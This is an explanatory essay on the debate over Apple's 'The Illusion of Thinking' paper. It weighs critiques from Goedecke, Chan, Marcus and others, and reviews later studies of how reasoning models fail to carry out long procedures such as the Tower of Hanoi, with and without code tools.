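Goedecke thinks the Tower of Hanoi is a worse test of reasoning than mathematics or programming. The Apple team avoided the usual mathematics and coding tests partly because the questions may be in the training data, but the solutions to famous puzzles are in the training data too. Developers also train reasoning models on mathematics and code, so a poor result on puzzles may be little evidence about progress elsewhere. He compares testing reasoning models on puzzles to judging language models by their Petrarchan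 sonnets. Solving a long Tower of Hanoi puzzle also depends on following an algorithm the way a computer does, which most mathematics problems don't require. He suspects that the team chose puzzles because they are easy to make larger.

The point about training partly supports Apple's conclusion, which is about generalizable reasoning, because a model that reasons well only about the kinds of problems it was trained on has not generalized. The point about algorithms is a stronger objection. Once a solver knows the Tower of Hanoi procedure, a longer list of moves tests accuracy and persistence but requires no new ideas.

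Goedecke later added a note with what he considers the best counterargument from readers, which is that he concentrated on the Tower of Hanoi, while the models failed other puzzles at far fewer moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves, too few for tedium to explain the failure. Because River Crossing also requires search, this failure is better evidence of weak reasoning than a failure on the Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks. But it is evidence about particular models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same puzzle.

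### The comparison with people

Goedecke also asks how many people could sit down and correctly work out a thousand Tower of Hanoi moves. His argument has three steps:

1. Many people could not write out the 1,023 moves for 10 disks without an error.
2. Those people can reason.
3. Failing the task therefore does not show an inability to reason.

Chan counts himself among these people and says he would write a script instead. The argument is valid, and hardly anyone would dispute the second step. It shows that failure alone does not prove a model is unable to reason. It does not show that the models can reason, and people and models may fail for different reasons. Goedecke thinks people would fail because they lack patience.

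The first step is plausible, but no one seems to have measured how well people write out long Tower of Hanoi solutions. Psychologists have used much smaller puzzles. For *The effect of mode of presentation on Tower of Hanoi problem solving*, Fansher, Shah and Hélie (2022) recruited 138 students who did not know the puzzle and gave them 15 minutes to solve it with four disks, then 15 minutes with five. For each puzzle, the students either moved the disks on a computer screen or tracked them mentally, speaking each move aloud while looking at a fixed picture. A second experiment repeated the comparison with people recruited online. People were more likely to finish on the screen, but used fewer moves when they worked mentally. Five disks take at least 31 moves, while ten take at least 1,023.

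Solving the Tower of Hanoi with a toy is also a different task from writing a perfect list of moves. Marcus, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, writes that a bright and patient seven-year-old can solve the puzzle with practice. A child with a toy can see where every disk is and take back a bad move. In Fansher and colleagues' study, people used a computer program that showed an error message when they tried an illegal move and let them carry on. The models Apple tested had to write out the whole list, and one illegal move meant failure.

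A model can write down the position after each move in its reasoning trace, so the closest human equivalent is a person with pen and paper. To have an even chance of listing every move correctly for the 10-disk Tower of Hanoi, that person could average only about one uncorrected mistake per 1,500 moves.

In *A Comment on "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), of the drug company Pfizer, also criticize the lack of a human comparison. They point out that a person who realized a puzzle needed thousands of moves would probably stop trying. The models' falling effort on large puzzles might be a similar response.

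Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple paper's lead authors, told Marcus that his team was arguing that the models' reasoning traces show a process that is not logical, not that models are unintelligent because they have limits and humans don't. The objection that humans have limits too is therefore a better response to the headlines about the paper than to the team's argument.

Marcus accepts that the comparison with people exposes a weakness in the paper. He says many people make mistakes with 8 disks, though he gives no data. But he argues that people invented computers to do long calculations reliably, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should combine human adaptability with that reliability. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he adds that a model that succeeds with 6 disks and fails with 8 gives an illusion of mastery, and that users can't know in advance where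 it will fail next.

Chan answers that this changes the meaning of general intelligence. He grants that AGI in Marcus's sense must write out 1,023 moves flawlessly, but says people have intelligence that works across many domains without this ability and includes noticing when a program would do the job better. The software developer Simon Willison sets the question of AGI aside and cares only whether the models are useful today to people who understand their limits. Marcus's worry about reliability is serious for that purpose, but it is not a reason to think that the models cannot reason.

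### Giving the models the algorithm

Mirzadeh put more weight on the experiment in which the team supplied the solution. The Apple researchers added an outline of the recursive Tower of Hanoi algorithm to the usual prompt and told the model it could use this as a scratchpad. They expected the outline to help, because finding a solution should take much more computation than following one, but it did not.

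Goedecke and Chan both explain this by saying that the models already knew the algorithm. It appears often in training data, and Chan had seen Claude write it out correctly before giving a wrong list of moves. The prompt also offered the algorithm only as an aid, so a model that was going to avoid working through every move could still do so.

In their revision, the Apple researchers tested whether supplying the algorithm had made no difference only because the models already knew it. They supplied an algorithm for Checker Jumping, a puzzle they think is less familiar to the models, and it didn't help either. However, this algorithm was a trial-and-error search, so the models still had to find the solution themselves. A rule that leads straight to the solution would have been a fairer test.

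Both sides largely agree that in the Tower of Hanoi the models had a method and failed to carry it out. Khan and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that the problem is execution. The two sides disagree over whether execution is part of reasoning. The Apple researchers include it, along with understanding the problem and exploring possible solutions. By that definition the models did fail at reasoning, but the definition would also count a tired person's slip in long division as a failure of reasoning.

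### Letting the models write programs

Chan questions judging a language model by itself when popular chat apps let it run code. The models Apple tested could easily write a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi, and could explain the solution. He takes this as evidence that they understand the puzzle.

Khan and colleagues tested tool use on River Crossing with two OpenAI models, the reasoning model o4-mini and the ordinary model GPT-4o. Without tools, o4-mini failed the puzzle with five pairs and a three-person boat, and it sometimes answered that solvable puzzles were "logically impossible". When the models could run Python code, both solved this puzzle and several smaller ones, usually by writing a program to search the possible crossings.

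GPT-4o and o4-mini both started with a bad plan for a river-crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o used its program to carry out the plan and presented an invalid solution. o4-mini simulated its plan, which failed, and then switched to moving people across in pairs, which worked.

This evidence is thin because it comes from a few chat sessions and the 20-pair puzzle has a simple, repetitive solution. Still, access to a programming tool did not make the puzzle trivial. Both models had the same tool, but only one used it to catch its own mistake.

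The Apple researchers object that letting a model use tools would not show whether it understands a puzzle, because standard programs for solving the puzzle are probably in the training data. They and Marcus both compare this to a mathematics exam in which a student complains about having to integrate by hand when software gives the answer instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands. Marcus adds that a model may just be retrieving code from the web, which would help less with a new problem. He also sees success with code as support for his long-held view that AI should combine neural networks with symbolic methods.

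A Tower of Hanoi program is indeed weak evidence of understanding, because so many copies of it exist. But the exam analogy doesn't suit a list of the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks. A teacher checking that a student understood the puzzle would ask for the method and perhaps the moves for three or four disks, and the models can give both.

The Apple team also doubts that a model could write complex code if it can't carry out steps reliably. But in Khan and colleagues' sessions, o4-mini wrote a working search program for a puzzle it couldn't solve in text, though the program was a standard one. The Apple researchers accept that tool use becomes valuable when no program is known and the model has to work one out.

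### Approximating an algorithm

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has argued for several years that people read too much into reasoning traces. Marcus says Kambhampati was perhaps the first to find this kind of failure in a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. But Kambhampati draws a milder conclusion than Marcus, writing in a message Marcus quotes that the models' failure to learn any single algorithm reliably is "not a complete deal killer on their use". He thinks of reasoning models as learning to approximate how an algorithm unfolds over longer and longer stretches.

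On this view, a model can get 100 moves right without having a procedure that guarantees the next 100. That would fit the finding that Claude sometimes fails earlier with 12 disks than with 10. It is less clear how this view fits the million-step experiment, in which a model applied a supplied rule to single moves about as reliably on large puzzles as on small ones.

*Performative Thinking?* (2025) compared the length of models' reasoning traces with the difficulty of the mazes they were solving. Trace length appeared to correlate with difficulty when the test mazes were similar to those in training, but the correlation vanished as the mazes became less similar. The paper concludes that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data. If this also holds for the models Apple tested, token count is a poor measure of effort, and the drop in "reasoning effort" on large puzzles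 is less significant than the Apple team thought.

### Measuring execution by itself

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that required no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each request listed one or more of these words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

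Without extended reasoning, most models got the first step right almost every time but soon made mistakes. The best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 requests without an error. Ordinary models also became less accurate on later requests when the researchers put wrong totals into the conversation history, but reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not.

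Sinha and colleagues then measured how many numbers each reasoning model could add up in one answer at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The team concludes that people should not mistake failures to carry out a procedure for an inability to reason.

Their mathematics also shows why a collapse at some length need not indicate a fundamental barrier. At a constant accuracy p per step, the chance of a perfect run falls to 50% after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore delay the collapse to a much greater length.

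Adding numbers is easier to break up than the Tower of Hanoi, as a model can add them in any order, whereas each disk move depends on the ones before it. GPT-5's score doesn't mean that it could write out 2,176 disk moves. On the Tower of Hanoi itself, *Lost in Context* (2026) found only modest progress between two Claude models:

| Disks | Moves | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
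| 7 | 127 | 74% | 82% |
| 8 | 255 | 41% | 55% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8% | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better with 8 disks here than in Apple's experiment, where it almost always failed. The exact point of collapse evidently depends on how researchers run the test.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make a stronger case for a real limit. In their main task, a model had to rearrange a list of 8, 12 or 16 items by swapping neighbours. They tested twelve models, including o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy fell below 50% once a puzzle needed between 19 and 31 swaps, depending on the model. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17–42% by themselves and 76–94% when they could call a solver.

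Encouraging the models to reason for longer raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Guo and colleagues propose that a model tracks the current state less reliably as its reasoning gets longer, so each step is more error-prone than the last. For GPT-4o, they estimate an error rate of about 2% at the start, rising by 0.1 percentage points with each step. At those rates, the model has an even chance of completing about 22 steps without an error.

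These limits do not carry over directly to other tasks. Guo and colleagues put R1's limit at 29 swaps, but in *Lost in Context* R1 solved 60% of the 7-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which take 127 moves. The researchers acknowledge that the gain from tools is a best case, because the solver was exact and did the whole search for the model.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested something closer to ordinary tool use by letting four Qwen3 models run code. The reasoning versions, which fell to near-chance accuracy on long problems without code, stayed accurate at every length tested when they could run it. Small models without extended reasoning also improved, but they still got worse as the problems got longer. Models therefore have trouble keeping track of many steps in text, but much less trouble when a program keeps track for them.

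### What a convincing claim would need

Chan does not rule out fundamental limits, but he asks three things of anyone who claims to have found one. The first is evidence from strong empirical trends or from theory that applies to real models, because limits found in toy problems have often not mattered elsewhere. Apple's four puzzles do not meet this standard. Guo and colleagues come closer because they propose a mechanism and include software and database tasks in their tests.

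Chan also wants critics to address the reasons people have high hopes for language models, such as their broad knowledge and their ability to write code and act as software agents. This means explaining why the limit has not prevented those successes and why it will matter in future. The Apple paper does not attempt this, and models' success with tools makes it harder.

Finally, critics need to show why the limit will persist while researchers are working to overcome it. Chan points out that GPT-3 could barely do two-digit arithmetic in 2020. Guo and colleagues tried to remove the limit through training and gained less than one percentage point, but they trained only one small model, Llama-3.1-8B.
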